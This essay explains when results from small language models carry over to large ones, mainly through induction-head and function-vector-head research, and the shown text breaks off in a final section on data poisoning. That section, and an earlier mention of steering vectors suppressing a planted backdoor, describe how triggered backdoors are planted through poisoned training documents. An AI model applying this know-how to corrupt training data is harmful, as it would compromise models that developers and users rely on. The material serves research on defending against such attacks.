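# Scale-independent mechanisms as grounds for trusting small-model results

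## The argument from mechanism, and what counts as scale

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples. In a language model the examples are text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network learns to predict the next token. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a network's size. Many academic experiments use networks with a few million to a few billion parameters. The largest commercial language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and are trained on trillions of tokens.

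Training a frontier language model takes tens of thousands of graphics processors, according to *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026), and is so expensive that even a developer may get only one attempt at full size. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one run of a one-billion-parameter model costs as much as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters, if the training data grow in step with the model. Researchers therefore experiment on a proxy model, a small model trained in order to predict what a larger one will do, and then have to explain why anyone should expect the result to hold for the larger model.

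To apply a small-model result to larger models, researchers can extend a trend by measuring the result at several sizes and continuing the line, or they can argue from mechanism. In an argument from mechanism, a researcher finds a result in small models, works out what produces it, and points out that no step in the explanation depends on the number of parameters. Such an explanation is called a scale-independent mechanism. The argument runs as follows.

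1. In small models, mechanism M produces result R.
2. No step of M depends on parameter count.
3. M also operates in the large model, and nothing there overrides it.

So R holds in the large model.

Under premise 2, if M runs undisturbed in the large model, it produces the same R at the same strength. Premise 3 is the assumption that M does run undisturbed there, which premise 2 does not establish. The two premises are easy to confuse because a rule that doesn't mention size seems to apply at every size. However, a larger system may contain something that interferes with the mechanism. For example, wood burns by the same chemistry in any building, but large buildings have sprinklers that can put the fire out.

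Researchers mostly replace M with a statistic of the data, a property of the optimizer or a recurring circuit. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses two statistics measured from the training text to predict how fast a language model's error falls as the amount of text grows. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe an optimizer property, the tendency of the error surface's curvature under plain gradient descent to climb and then hover near 2/η, where η is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found a recurring circuit, components that attend to the immediately preceding token, in models of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

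### Which evidence supports which premise

Controlled experiments on small models support premise 1. König and colleagues write the effect of a change *a* to a training recipe ψ, measured on an outcome *y*, as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

the average outcome with the change minus the average outcome without it. Small models make both averages affordable. An experimenter can train many pairs that differ in one respect only, so the difference reflects a real cause and not noise or a confounder. It does not yet identify the mechanism. For that, researchers use ablation: they disable a component, or remove one factor from the experiment, and see whether R goes away.

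Premise 2 requires a derivation, or at least a close reading of the explanation. The language-statistics result, for example, gives the exponent of the learning curve as α = γ/(2β), where γ describes how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer, and β describes how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. Both are properties of the text, and the formula doesn't include the parameter count. But the formula applies only in the data-limited regime, where performance is limited by the amount of text rather than the size of the network, and only if the model's remaining error over contexts it can already exploit shrinks fast enough. These conditions concern the learner, and a network too small for its data would not meet them, so size can still matter even though it isn't in the formula.

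Testing several small sizes also gives some evidence about premise 2, but it is limited. Trott's four models span a factor of about 30 in size, and the gap between the largest of them and a frontier model is much larger.

No amount of small-model work can establish premise 3, the assumption that τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′), where ψ is the recipe that matters and ψ′ is its scaled-down version. König and colleagues are firm that experiments on proxy models alone cannot settle this and that someone has to train or test a larger model, which is difficult when outsiders cannot study the large model directly. They allow that theory, or a long record of similar results transferring, can support the assumption.

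This is also the premise most often left unstated. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) studies how models cope with artificial languages that break the rules of human ones. It defends using GPT-2 small, a model of 124 million parameters, on the ground that results transfer easily to most language models because they share an architecture. It then adds that far more powerful models would have given less obvious results, since they can overcome impossible languages by memory alone. If memory outweighs the preference under study, that is an override of the kind premise 3 rules out. The shared architecture means that M can operate in the large model, but this defence gives no reason to think that M still determines the outcome there.

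### What changes when a model is "scaled"

Premise 2 mentions only parameter count. In practice, several other things change along with it.

Parameter count depends on both width, the size of each layer's internal representation, and depth, the number of layers. In a standard transformer (the architecture behind current language models), the count is roughly 12 × depth × width², excluding the vocabulary tables. A network with 24 layers of width 512 and one with 6 layers of width 1,024 therefore both have about 75 million parameters. If an explanation involves passing a signal through many layers, its predictions for these two networks will be very different.

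Widening a network can also have different effects. Simon and colleagues review what happens as layers grow infinitely wide. If the output weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, the network's internal features hardly change during training. If they shrink in proportion to 1/width, the features adapt to the data. The phrase "a wider network" is therefore incomplete without specifying how the other settings change with width. Depth raises a similar problem.

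Then there is data. Tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens divided by parameter count, measures how much text a model gets relative to its size. The standard reference point comes from compute-optimal training, the split of a compute budget between parameters and data that gives the lowest loss (average prediction error). With N parameters and D tokens, loss follows approximately

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

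where E is the error that no amount of scale removes and the other letters are fitted constants. Training costs about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger N means a smaller D. Minimizing L under that constraint makes the best N grow as compute to the power b/(a+b), and the best D as compute to the power a/(a+b). If the two exponents are about equal, parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate and their ratio stays constant. The Chinchilla study of 2022 put that ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter.

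Training duration is the number of weight updates, and batch size is the number of tokens in each update. Their product is the total number of training tokens, D. Their best values also change with scale, though not always with parameter count, N. The Step Law, a formula that Li and colleagues fitted in 2025 to models of 59 million to one billion parameters, gives the best batch size as 0.58 × D^0.571 tokens, which depends only on D. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the fit on models of 0.25 to 2 million parameters in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* They also found no dependence on N, but the best batch size grew much faster with D, with an exponent of 0.931.

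Take a 70-million-parameter model trained at the compute-optimal ratio, as an academic group might do, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens.

| | Small model | Large model | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 million | 7 billion | 100 |
| Training tokens | 1.4 billion | 2 trillion | about 1,430 |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | about 286 | about 14 |
| Batch size under the Step Law | about 97,000 tokens | about 6.1 million tokens | about 63 |
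| Number of updates at that batch size | about 14,500 | about 326,000 | about 23 |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^17 operations | 8.4 × 10^22 operations | about 143,000 |

The large model's batch size and the row after it are rough estimates, because the formula was calibrated only up to 100 billion tokens and is used here well beyond that. The larger model would normally also be wider and deeper. Someone who finds R in the small model but not in the large one therefore can't attribute the difference to parameter count, because almost everything else changed as well. No comparison between these two sizes can hold everything fixed, since training both on the same number of tokens cuts tokens per parameter a hundredfold, and keeping that ratio fixed takes a hundred times as many tokens.

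In Trott's study, how closely models of different sizes match depends on how training progress is measured. Trott used Pythia, a public family of models all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens. In all four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, the heads that attend to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 updates, or 2 billion tokens. The four sizes therefore nearly coincide when plotted against tokens, but they would be far apart when plotted against tokens per parameter, since 2 billion tokens is about 143 per parameter for the smallest model and 5 for the largest. Because 1,000 updates meant the same 2 billion tokens in each model, the data don't show whether the heads depend on the amount of text or on the number of updates. A researcher would need to know which it is to predict when the heads will emerge in a run with batches ten times as large.

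### Hidden scale dependence and cancellation

An explanation that does not mention parameter count can therefore still be wrong for larger models. A hidden scale dependence is a step in the explanation that changes with model size, data, training length or depth, but whose change is left unstated.

In an invented example, a researcher plants an odd document early in training and finds that the small model retains only a faint trace of it at the end. The proposed mechanism is overwriting: each later update erases a little of what earlier ones wrote. Overwriting also operates in the large model, but how much "a little" is depends on model size, because experimenters usually give larger models a lower learning rate, so each update changes less. If each update erases 0.1 per cent of the trace in the small model, the share left after 2,000 updates is 0.999^2000, or about 14 per cent. If each update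 erases 0.01 per cent in the large model, the share left is 0.9999^2000, or about 82 per cent.

If the large model trains ten times as long, 20,000 updates follow the document and the surviving share is 0.9999^20000, again about 14 per cent. This is an example of cancellation, in which a result stays constant across sizes because two size-dependent effects offset each other. The researcher correctly predicted that the large model would keep as little as the small one, but the reason given, that size plays no part in overwriting, is false. The results agree only as long as learning rate and training length change in opposite directions by the same factor. If the large run continues to 100,000 updates, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the trace remains.

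Cancellation is more troublesome than a hidden dependence on its own, because a check at the larger size will confirm the prediction. A hidden dependence alone shows up as a miss, or sometimes as a drift. In Trott's data, previous-token heads appear at nearly the same point in training in every size, but larger models develop them slightly earlier, more steeply and to a higher peak. "They emerge at about 2 billion tokens" is a decent approximation between 14 and 410 million parameters. How well it holds outside that range depends on what causes the drift.

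### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) base a policy proposal on this argument. In *Position*, a paper from the company Martian, they propose that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to release a small "analog" with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the parameters and the same training data and objectives. The analog would also go through a final stage of distillation, in which it learns to imitate the large model. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost about $93,000. Outsiders would develop safety methods on the analog, and the methods would then carry over to the original.

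They give two reasons to expect this. One is that networks of different sizes come to represent the world in similar ways, because the same regularities in the data shape them all. The other is that capabilities grow continuously with size rather than in jumps. As evidence, they cite experiments with steering vectors, which are directions added to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment, a vector found in a model with 0.5 billion parameters cut the trigger rate of a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. In another, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters reproduced their effects in a model with 8 billion.

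These results support premise 3 over a short distance. The largest gap between source and target is eightfold, while an analog at 0.5 to 5 per cent of its original's size would be 20 to 200 times smaller. The experimenters also transferred each vector using a map between the two models' internal representations, and fitting such a map requires access to the large model. Of the general reasons, continuous growth is weaker than constancy. In the example above, the share of the odd document that survives also changes smoothly with the learning rate, yet it goes from 14 to 82 per cent. Similar representations are a better reason, but the evidence is that similarity *increases* with size, which supports inferences between two large models more than inferences from a small model to a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may arise only at frontier scale and never appear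 in an analog.

Simon and colleagues make a more theoretical case. They argue that a science of how networks learn is taking shape, which they call "learning mechanics" by analogy with physics. Two of their lines of evidence bear on premises 2 and 3. The first is that networks become mathematically simpler as their width or depth goes to infinity. Many theorists suspect that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. If that is right, a small network and a large one approximate the same object, the small one more coarsely, and anything true of the limit should hold in both once they are big enough. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and list it among the open problems. They also warn that theorists have to choose the right limit. Letting the number of parameters go to infinity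 while the dataset stays fixed fails to reproduce how loss varies with size in real networks, so the theory may have to include the ratio of data to parameters.

Their other line of evidence is regularity across systems. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and networks trained on different tasks form similar internal representations. They write that a precise account of this regularity would give confidence that theory developed for one model carries over to many others. That is premise 3, but they acknowledge that it still needs justification, because how similar two networks look depends heavily on the measure used, and nobody has settled on the right one. They also expect their theory to break down in many small-scale and handcrafted cases, which should concern anyone who uses very small models.

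Romanyukov and colleagues suggest the opposing view, that small models may behave as "qualitatively different systems" with their own best training settings, rather than as reduced copies of large ones. Their experiments only partly support this. The Step Law's recommended learning rate was too high for their tiny models by a median factor of four, but a power law of the same form fitted well with new constants. They also switched to children's stories and a much smaller vocabulary, so model size was not the only difference from the original study.

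Lourie and colleagues go further in their reply, arguing that small models look erratic because they are much more sensitive to hyperparameters, the training settings an experimenter chooses. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could find no regular relation between size and loss. With 256 combinations, the relation was clear and accurate from models of only 4 million parameters upward. The share of random settings that landed close to the best achievable loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. I find this persuasive for loss, but it raises a problem for anyone arguing from mechanism. An experiment that uses one default setting at every size has a hidden scale dependence, because the default will tend to worsen the small model's results more than the large model's.

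People also care about results other than loss, such as benchmark scores. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models perform no better than chance until the training budget is large. Below such a threshold, a proxy model has no R to study, so the argument from mechanism cannot be applied. A subtler problem arises when R appears in small models but the ability that would override it emerges only above the threshold. Every small-model experiment would then support premises 1 and 2 without revealing that premise 3 is false.

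## When induction heads form and how much they explain

The best-known recurring circuit in language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern by copying what came next the last time the pattern appeared. Researchers have found induction heads in language models of every size they have examined, as long as the model has at least two layers, so they are a natural first case for the argument from mechanism. If the same circuit forms at every size, a small model might show when in training it will form in a large one, and which of the large model's abilities depend on it. So far, small models have predicted the timing fairly well, but they have been poor predictors of how much the heads contribute in a large model.

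### How the circuit works

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a text, and its layers add information to these vectors one after another. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that token and all the earlier ones. It then adds information from those tokens to the current token's vector, in proportion to their weights. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

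Suppose a text mentions Marta Kowalska, and "Marta" appears again a few paragraphs later. Call the first name A and the surname B, and treat each as one token. An induction circuit predicts the surname in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one just before it. At B, it records that the preceding token was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second A, with these records. The record at B matches, so the head attends to B.
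3. The induction head copies B's identity into the current token's vector, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network on a matching task and read the circuit directly from its weights. The first layer attended to the previous position, and the second to the token that carried the matching record.

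The circuit needs two layers because B's vector at first contains nothing about A, and a head at the second A cannot pick out B until an earlier layer has written that record. According to theoretical work cited in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), a single layer can do the same task only if its width grows exponentially. The circuit requires depth but no particular parameter count, so a one-layer network could not contain this two-layer circuit even with a great many parameters.

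### The 2022 evidence

Interest in the circuit grew after a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues), proposed that the circuit explains most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. The proposal also covered looser versions of the circuit, which match tokens that are only similar to A and predict something similar to B.

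Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because the model has more context. The loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500 is now called the token-loss difference, and a larger value means the model gains more from the extra context.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 transformers over the course of training and more than 50,000 tests in which a single attention head was disabled. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training. Most of the models' in-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss was on tokens late in the context than on earlier ones, appeared in the same period. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement to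 that time too. In small models, disabling the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. Some heads that met the narrow definition of an induction head, which is based on copying repeated random tokens, also handled more abstract patterns.

For large models, Olsson and colleagues made the argument from mechanism. Much of what they measured changed smoothly from small models to large ones, and they thought the simplest explanation was that the mechanism was the same. But they wrote that their case was stronger for small models. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models made only of attention layers, and as medium and causal in small models that also had feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In large models, they rated it as medium and only correlational, and anything else that formed in the same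 period would have produced the same correlation.

### A formula for the time of emergence

Aoyama and colleagues asked whether they could predict, before training a model, when its induction heads would form. They trained networks of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens each, varying the batch size and context length, and added six Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To detect the heads, they fed each model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that should come next. During training, this score stays flat, then climbs steeply and levels off. They defined emergence as the start of the climb.

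Their fitted formula for the number of updates before emergence is

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

Here B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence, so one update covers B × C tokens. The Pythia models used B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. The numerator is about 574,000, and the denominator is 1,024^0.37 × 2,048^0.62, or about 13 × 113, which gives roughly 390 updates. At 2.1 million tokens per update, the heads should begin to form after about 0.8 billion tokens.

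Trott's data left open whether heads emerge after a set number of updates or a set number of tokens. According to the formula, both numbers depend on batch size for induction heads. Making the batch ten times as large cuts the required updates to 43 per cent of the original number but raises the required tokens by a factor of 4.3.

Those figures probably exaggerate the benefit of very large batches. When Aoyama and colleagues repeated some runs with different random seeds, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 sequences cut the average emergence time from about 970 updates to about 810, a fall of 16 per cent rather than the 40 per cent the formula predicts. This weaker effect at large batch sizes may be one reason why 390 updates looks early for Pythia, where Trott saw previous-token heads emerge at around 1,000. Another is that the formula estimates when the climb starts, while other researchers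 often report when the heads are plainly visible.

When converted into tokens, the formula's predictions correlate with the observed values at r = 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy. The conversion multiplies both predictions and observations by B × C, which varies about four-thousandfold across the runs, so even a mediocre formula would correlate strongly. A better test is to fit the formula on four fifths of the runs and predict the number of updates in the rest. On this test, the formula explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variance, which is still good for two variables.

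### How far the result is independent of size

Aoyama and colleagues added parameter count to the formula and estimated its exponent at −0.0027, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.966). The margin of error still allows emergence to come nearly twice as early or nearly twice as late in the largest model as in the smallest. They concluded that emergence doesn't depend on model size, and wrote that the law holds over more than three orders of magnitude in size. But their models range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140, or slightly more than two orders of magnitude. They also gave the range of tokens per update as five orders of magnitude, but it runs from 500 to 2 million, which is about three and a half.

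Only four of the 35 runs behind the formula had more than 350 million parameters. All four were Pythia models, and every Pythia model had the same batch size and context length. The Pythia models allow a clean comparison of sizes at that one setting, which is good evidence that size matters little there. They can't show whether batch size and context length have the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model as in a small one. Applying the formula to a large model with a different batch size therefore relies on exponents that come from models of 350 million parameters or fewer.

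The case for size independence would be stronger if we could explain it. The obvious candidate is a statistic of the training text, since induction heads are useful only if pairs of tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues first selected natural text with more or fewer repeated pairs, holding batch size and context length fixed. More repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started to form and reach a higher score, but had no significant effect on when they started.

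They then generated text in which they could set two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is the share of those repeats that also bring back the earlier token's follower. If 40 tokens in a hundred are repeats and 20 of the 40 have the same follower as before, frequency is 0.4 and reliability is 0.5. Across 60 models trained on different combinations, heads formed only above a boundary of roughly

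reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378.

Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. Induction heads never formed at a reliability of 0.1, however often tokens recurred, but at a frequency of 0.1 they formed once reliability reached 0.3. In another experiment, with fully artificial languages, other properties of the text mattered only near the boundary between heads forming and not forming. Near that boundary, heads formed only if the language had both word categories and a few very common words alongside many rare ones, as natural languages do.

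These experiments suggest a plausible cause in the data. But all 60 models had the same two-layer design, 50 million parameters and a context of only 64 tokens, so the experiments can't show whether a larger network would need less repetition. The comparison across sizes also used different corpora. In stretches of 1,024 tokens, reliability is about 0.54 in the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, and 0.14 in the smaller models' web text. Since repetition had little effect on the starting point, this difference may not matter much for timing.

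### Context length in theory and in practice

According to the formula, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about 35 per cent. Muşat and colleagues derived a result in the opposite direction for a task in which a network reads N pairs, each an item and its label, and then has to give the label for one of the items. They proved that the time until an induction head emerges grows as N², so doubling the number of pairs quadruples that time.

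Their proof starts from a simplified two-layer network with 28D² weights, where D is the length of each item's vector. If all the weights start at zero and the inputs have no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever D is. Three of these form the induction circuit. One makes each label attend to its item, another makes the query attend to the label whose recorded item matches it, and the third sends that label to the output. When the researchers trained only these three quantities, the circuit emerged in almost the same way, and slightly sooner.

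The quadratic growth comes from diluted training signals. An untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of its output. This weak signal trains the output step in time proportional to N. The matching step also needs a record from the first layer, which is diluted too, so its training signal is only about 1/N² and it takes time proportional to N² to learn. Once both steps are learned, the first layer gets a strong signal and learns quickly.

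The two results differ because a longer context adds training signal in only one of them. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the network makes one prediction per sequence and each update averages over all possible data, so extra pairs only add wrong labels to choose from. In ordinary language training, a longer context also brings more predictions per update and more repeated pairs, and Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these benefits outweighed the harder search in most of their runs. They also saw hints that the heads emerged later at their longest contexts, up to 4,096 tokens, and warn that the formula may hold only until the benefits level off. At 8,192 tokens, four times Pythia's context, the formula predicts 58 per cent fewer updates. If the search had become the limiting factor by then, the heads would form later instead.

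The theorem also has a hidden dependence on scale. Parameter count doesn't appear in N², but the proof assumes that the vectors for all items and labels are at right angles to one another, which requires the vector dimension D to be at least 2N. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network that is narrow compared with its context. With 512-dimensional vectors, for example, it covers at most 256 pairs.

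### How much the heads contribute

A circuit can form at the usual point in a large model's training and still contribute little to the ability it explains in a small model. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry a compact summary of the task that a prompt demonstrates. For example, if the prompt lists words with their opposites, these heads produce a vector that stands for "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's internal activity can make the model give opposites even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

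To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with the recorded average. The head's score was how much this raised the probability of the correct answer.

The top 2 per cent of heads by this score overlapped little with the top 2 per cent of induction heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the others had between 5 and 15 per cent. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. An experimenter who removes the best induction heads will therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors, and may attribute the resulting damage to induction alone.

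Yin and Steinhardt addressed this using a method they call ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads, and when they removed function-vector heads, they kept the top 2 per cent of induction heads. They replaced the removed heads' outputs with averages, then measured the models' few-shot accuracy, which is accuracy on tasks with worked examples in the prompt. They used 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

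In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing induction heads and removing function-vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. The gap widened as models grew. Above a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy no more than removing heads at random, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. Yet the strongest induction heads scored about as high in the large models as in the small ones.

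This is how premise 3 of the argument from mechanism can fail. The circuit was present and working at every size, but in the larger models another mechanism accounted for most of the behavior. Finding induction heads in a large model, at full strength and formed at the expected time, would not have revealed this.

The 70-million-parameter result needs some caution because that model has only 48 attention heads, so the top 2 per cent is a single head, compared with about 20 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Its function-vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to develop function-vector heads. These scores did not rise steadily with size. They were highest in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, which have unusually wide heads for their size, so head width may matter as well as parameter count.

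Training length may also affect which heads a small model has. In Pythia, induction heads appeared at around update 1,000 and function-vector heads at around update 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. A 70-million-parameter model trained at the compute-optimal ratio stops after 1.4 billion tokens. If emergence depends mainly on tokens, such a model would have induction heads but no function-vector heads, and a researcher studying it could easily conclude that induction heads explain all in-context learning.

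### Why two measures of in-context learning disagree

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used, and the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type had about as much effect as removing random heads.

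The measures disagree because they test different abilities. In the few-shot tests, the correct answer did not appear in the prompt, so the model could not copy it and had to work out the task and apply it to a new word. Ordinary text, by contrast, repeats names and phrases, so a model has more to copy the further it reads.

Subtracting one loss from another adds to the disagreement. For example, a hypothetical model might have a loss of 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, a difference of 0.4. If removing function-vector heads raises both losses by 0.2, the model is clearly worse, but the difference is still 0.4. If removing induction heads raises the early loss by 0.05 and the late loss by 0.2, the difference falls to 0.25, even though the model is harmed less overall.

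In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) measured how much removing attention heads harmed performance at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The harm from removing function-vector heads largely levelled off after the first few tokens, while the harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Olsson and colleagues were therefore right that induction heads matter for the quantity they measured, but it was a mistake to assume that the same heads explain how large models learn tasks from examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

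### Later tests

Kapl and colleagues also came closest to replicating Yin and Steinhardt's work. They followed the same procedure on newly trained models in the 3-billion-parameter range and found the same split. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse held for the token-loss difference. They mainly compared the two types of head with each other, so their results confirm the ranking but not the stronger finding that induction heads matter no more than random ones.

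They also found that induction heads can matter more in one model than in another with roughly the same number of parameters. One of their models had 36 separate layers from the start. Another grew from four layers to 36 during training as they repeatedly duplicated a block of layers. A third reused one block of layers within each pass. The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads for both measures than the ordinary one did. In the grown model, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from just two heads in the original four layers. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance.

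The results in Sabry and Belz (2025), *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, although they first appear to differ. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text and removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. Few-shot scores fell by 22.6, 14.6 and 19.5 per cent respectively, with no sign of the heads becoming unimportant in the larger models. Removing the same number of random heads from the largest model lowered its scores by only 4 per cent. However, Sabry and Belz did not spare function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt did not spare them either, they also found that removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones. The smallest model's scores are weak evidence in any case, since removing random heads *improved* them by 17 per cent.

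Sabry and Belz's main experiment shows that a circuit's presence reveals little about how much it contributes to performance. They mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text to encourage induction. In the two smaller model sizes, this made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers, but few-shot scores hardly changed. At a billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on the tasks most like Yin and Steinhardt's. Its scores also fell the most when the researchers removed its induction heads, so those heads contributed more to its performance than the heads in the models trained on the repeated sequences did to theirs.

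Induction heads remain important for some tasks in larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing more than three of the strongest induction heads effectively stopped the model from detecting repeated patterns in prompts with ten examples, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). The decline that Yin and Steinhardt found is an average over 19 tasks, so it depends on which tasks they chose.

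Ablating a whole group of heads can also mislead, because a group whose removal changes nothing may still contain heads with large effects that cancel out. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) found heads with opposing effects among candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct answer, and others, the cancellers, suppressed it. The table shows how removing each group changed the model's preference for the correct answer on one of the two tasks, measured as a difference in log-probability.

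| Model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Pythia 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 |

Someone who removed both groups together would conclude that these heads are irrelevant at 410 million parameters, crucial at 1 billion and modestly important at 1.4 billion. The separate columns show that both groups were active in every model and that only the balance between them changed. Wang did not test induction heads, so this doesn't overturn Yin and Steinhardt's result, but it does make "no worse than random" weaker evidence of inactivity than it sounds.

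Induction heads could still play an important role in training large models. Yin and Steinhardt noticed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training, but they saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that the simple circuit helps the model learn the more complex one. If so, a model might need induction heads during training but not afterwards, and ablating them in the finished model would not reveal their earlier role. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) offers some evidence against a strict version of this idea. Models trained with less incentive to copy still developed function-vector heads and still needed them for tasks that copying can't solve.

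### Other circuits compared across sizes

Induction heads are unusually simple, and larger circuits might behave differently. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) traced several circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes tended to acquire each ability, and the components involved in it, after similar numbers of tokens. The most detailed analysis covered the circuit that identifies the recipient in an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Other heads replaced individual heads in this circuit during training, but the overall procedure stayed the same. Larger models used more components to carry it out.

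The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also grow with the model, but more slowly than the model itself, so they take up a smaller share of larger models. To isolate a circuit, researchers delete connections between components until only those needed for the task are left. This left 29 to 32 per cent of connections in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, but only about 3 per cent in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. By a rough count of its heads and layers, the larger model has about 57 times as many possible connections, so its circuit still contains five or six times as many connections as the small model's.

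The smallest model again differed from the rest. It got between 30 and 67 per cent of answers right, depending on how common the words were, while every larger model scored at least 92.9 per cent. An experimenter who tested only this 70-million-parameter model would have found an effect of word frequency that was not statistically significant at any other size. The isolated circuits also became less faithful as models grew, meaning that more of what the larger models did on the task came from outside the circuit. KL divergence, a measure of the gap between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, rose from about 0.25 in the smallest model to between 0.51 and 0.65 in the largest.

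## The number of poisoned documents needed to change a model

Data poisoning means planting harmful documents in text that someone else will use to train a model. Much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger.

Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that was poisoned, such as 0.1 per cent. By that measure, large models look safer because they train on more text. A 13-billion-parameter model at the compute-optimal ratio trains on 260 billion tokens, so poisoning 0.1 per cent would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the attack's success depends instead on the absolute number of poisoned documents, the extra text offers no such protection.

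There is a simple argument from mechanism for the absolute number. Each poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and the behaviour a little. Ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger, so it leaves the link alone, and after enough documents the behaviour appears. No step mentions parameter count or the amount of other text. (Ordinary facts raise a similar question, since a model usually has to meet a fact several times before it can recall it.)

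### The 72 pretraining runs

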